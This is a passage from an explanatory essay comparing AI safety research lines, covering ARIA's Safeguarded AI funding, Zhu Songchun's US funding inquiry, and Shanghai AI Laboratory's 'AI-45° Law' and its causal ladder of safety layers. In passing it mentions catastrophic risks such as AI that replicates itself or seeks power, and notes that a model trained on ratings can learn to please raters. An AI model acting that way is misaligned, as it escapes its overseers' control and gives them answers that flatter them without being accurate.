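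ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI is much more than the Chinese foundation offered in either of its two calls, though those were only two rounds of a longer programme. Safeguarded AI serves industrial and security interests too, since its main field is now cybersecurity, which matters to both companies and intelligence agencies. An industrial or military purpose need not make the research worse. For example, civilian engineers can use the software verification methods from HACMS, a DARPA programme.

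### The people who connect the two lines

The Chinese and Western lines of research share people as well as arguments, and some of the most useful evidence for Zhu's approach came from American defence research. Before he moved to China in 2020, Zhu was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he led one of the teams in DARPA's explainable AI programme, which helped fund the bottle-opening robot.

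Republican leaders of two House committees later opened an inquiry into Zhu's federal funding. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that the federal government had awarded at least $30 million in grants led by Zhu, and that a project he once led received $1.2 million from the Office of Naval Research in 2021, the year after he left. Lindsay McKenzie, a science policy reporter at the American Institute of Physics, also reported on the inquiry. Both accounts take their figures from a 2023 Newsweek investigation, so they do not confirm each other, and neither shows that Zhu himself received the 2021 money. The lawmakers were concerned about the transfer of technology to China, and the inquiry has no bearing on whether the technology is safe.

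Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, connects Zhu to guaranteed safe AI. He co-wrote "Dark, Beyond Deep" (2020) with Zhu and ten others, and "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" with sixteen others. "Dark, Beyond Deep" argues that machines need to understand things not visible in an image, such as what an object is for, what caused an event and what a person intends. A world model for a robot among people would need the same kinds of knowledge.

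Tenenbaum's two papers share the idea that a machine should have a structured model of the world, but not a view of where safety comes from. Having one author in common doesn't show that either group endorses the other's safety claims.

### Shanghai's plan for large models

Hannas and colleagues quote several other Chinese critics of large models, whose remedies differ from Zhang and Zhu's. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences believes people can build AI that benefits them only by imitating the brain's structure and evolution. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, who founded the large-model company Zhipu, thinks that scaling large models still has a long way to go, but that they also need contact with the physical world.

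Shanghai AI Laboratory wants to make large models safe instead of replacing them. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe current AI as "crippled" because its abilities grow fast while developers add safety afterwards, one patch at a time. Their "law" is a recommendation that capability and safety grow at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Systems whose safety lags far behind their capability enter a red zone of catastrophic risks, such as AI that replicates itself or seeks power. A yellow line before that zone is an early warning, at which developers would have to start stricter tests.

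The line's meaning depends on the scales used for capability and safety, and the paper doesn't define them. Suppose a new model's capability score rises from 100 to 120, while the share of attacks it resists rises from 50% to 60%. Both have grown by a fifth, so the developer can claim to be on the line. Measured in points, though, capability has risen by 20 and safety by only 10. A developer could choose whichever scale made its model look balanced.

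The technical part of the proposal is a "causal ladder", which borrows its three rungs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the loan example, the lowest rung is association: borrowers who use most of their credit tend to pay late. The next is intervention: what would happen if the bank lowered everyone's limit? The highest is the counterfactual: would this borrower have repaid if her limit had been lower? Yang and colleagues match each rung to a layer of safety methods:

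- In the approximate alignment layer, developers train a model on examples of good answers or remove the influence of harmful data.
- In the intervenable layer, people correct the model through feedback, or change its internal features and see how its behaviour responds. Future models should be "inherently interpretable", so that operators can follow each step of reasoning and alter it in real time.
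- In the reflectable layer, the model uses a world model to consider what would have followed from a different choice, and examines its own values.

Much of this causal language is an analogy. Training a model on human ratings belongs to the intervenable layer because people intervene in the training, but a model can learn to please its raters without learning what causes what. The world models in the highest layer may also be opaque networks.

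Still, the proposal combines ideas that the other groups keep separate. It calls for interpretability by design, as Rudin does, and for a model that reflects on values, which is close to Zhu's position. It also distinguishes safety built into a system from external assurance, and cites the guaranteed-safe paper when discussing where to set danger thresholds. It calls for "safety verification" during reasoning, but not for the mathematical proofs that distinguish guaranteed safe AI.

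Yang and colleagues leave all empirical tests to later work, so their paper provides no evidence that large models can become readable enough to correct in real time. It does show that a leading Chinese laboratory shares Zhang's and Zhu's worries about opaque systems. But the laboratory thinks developers can pursue readable reasoning, causal models and better values within the large-model approach, which Zhu considers a dead end.
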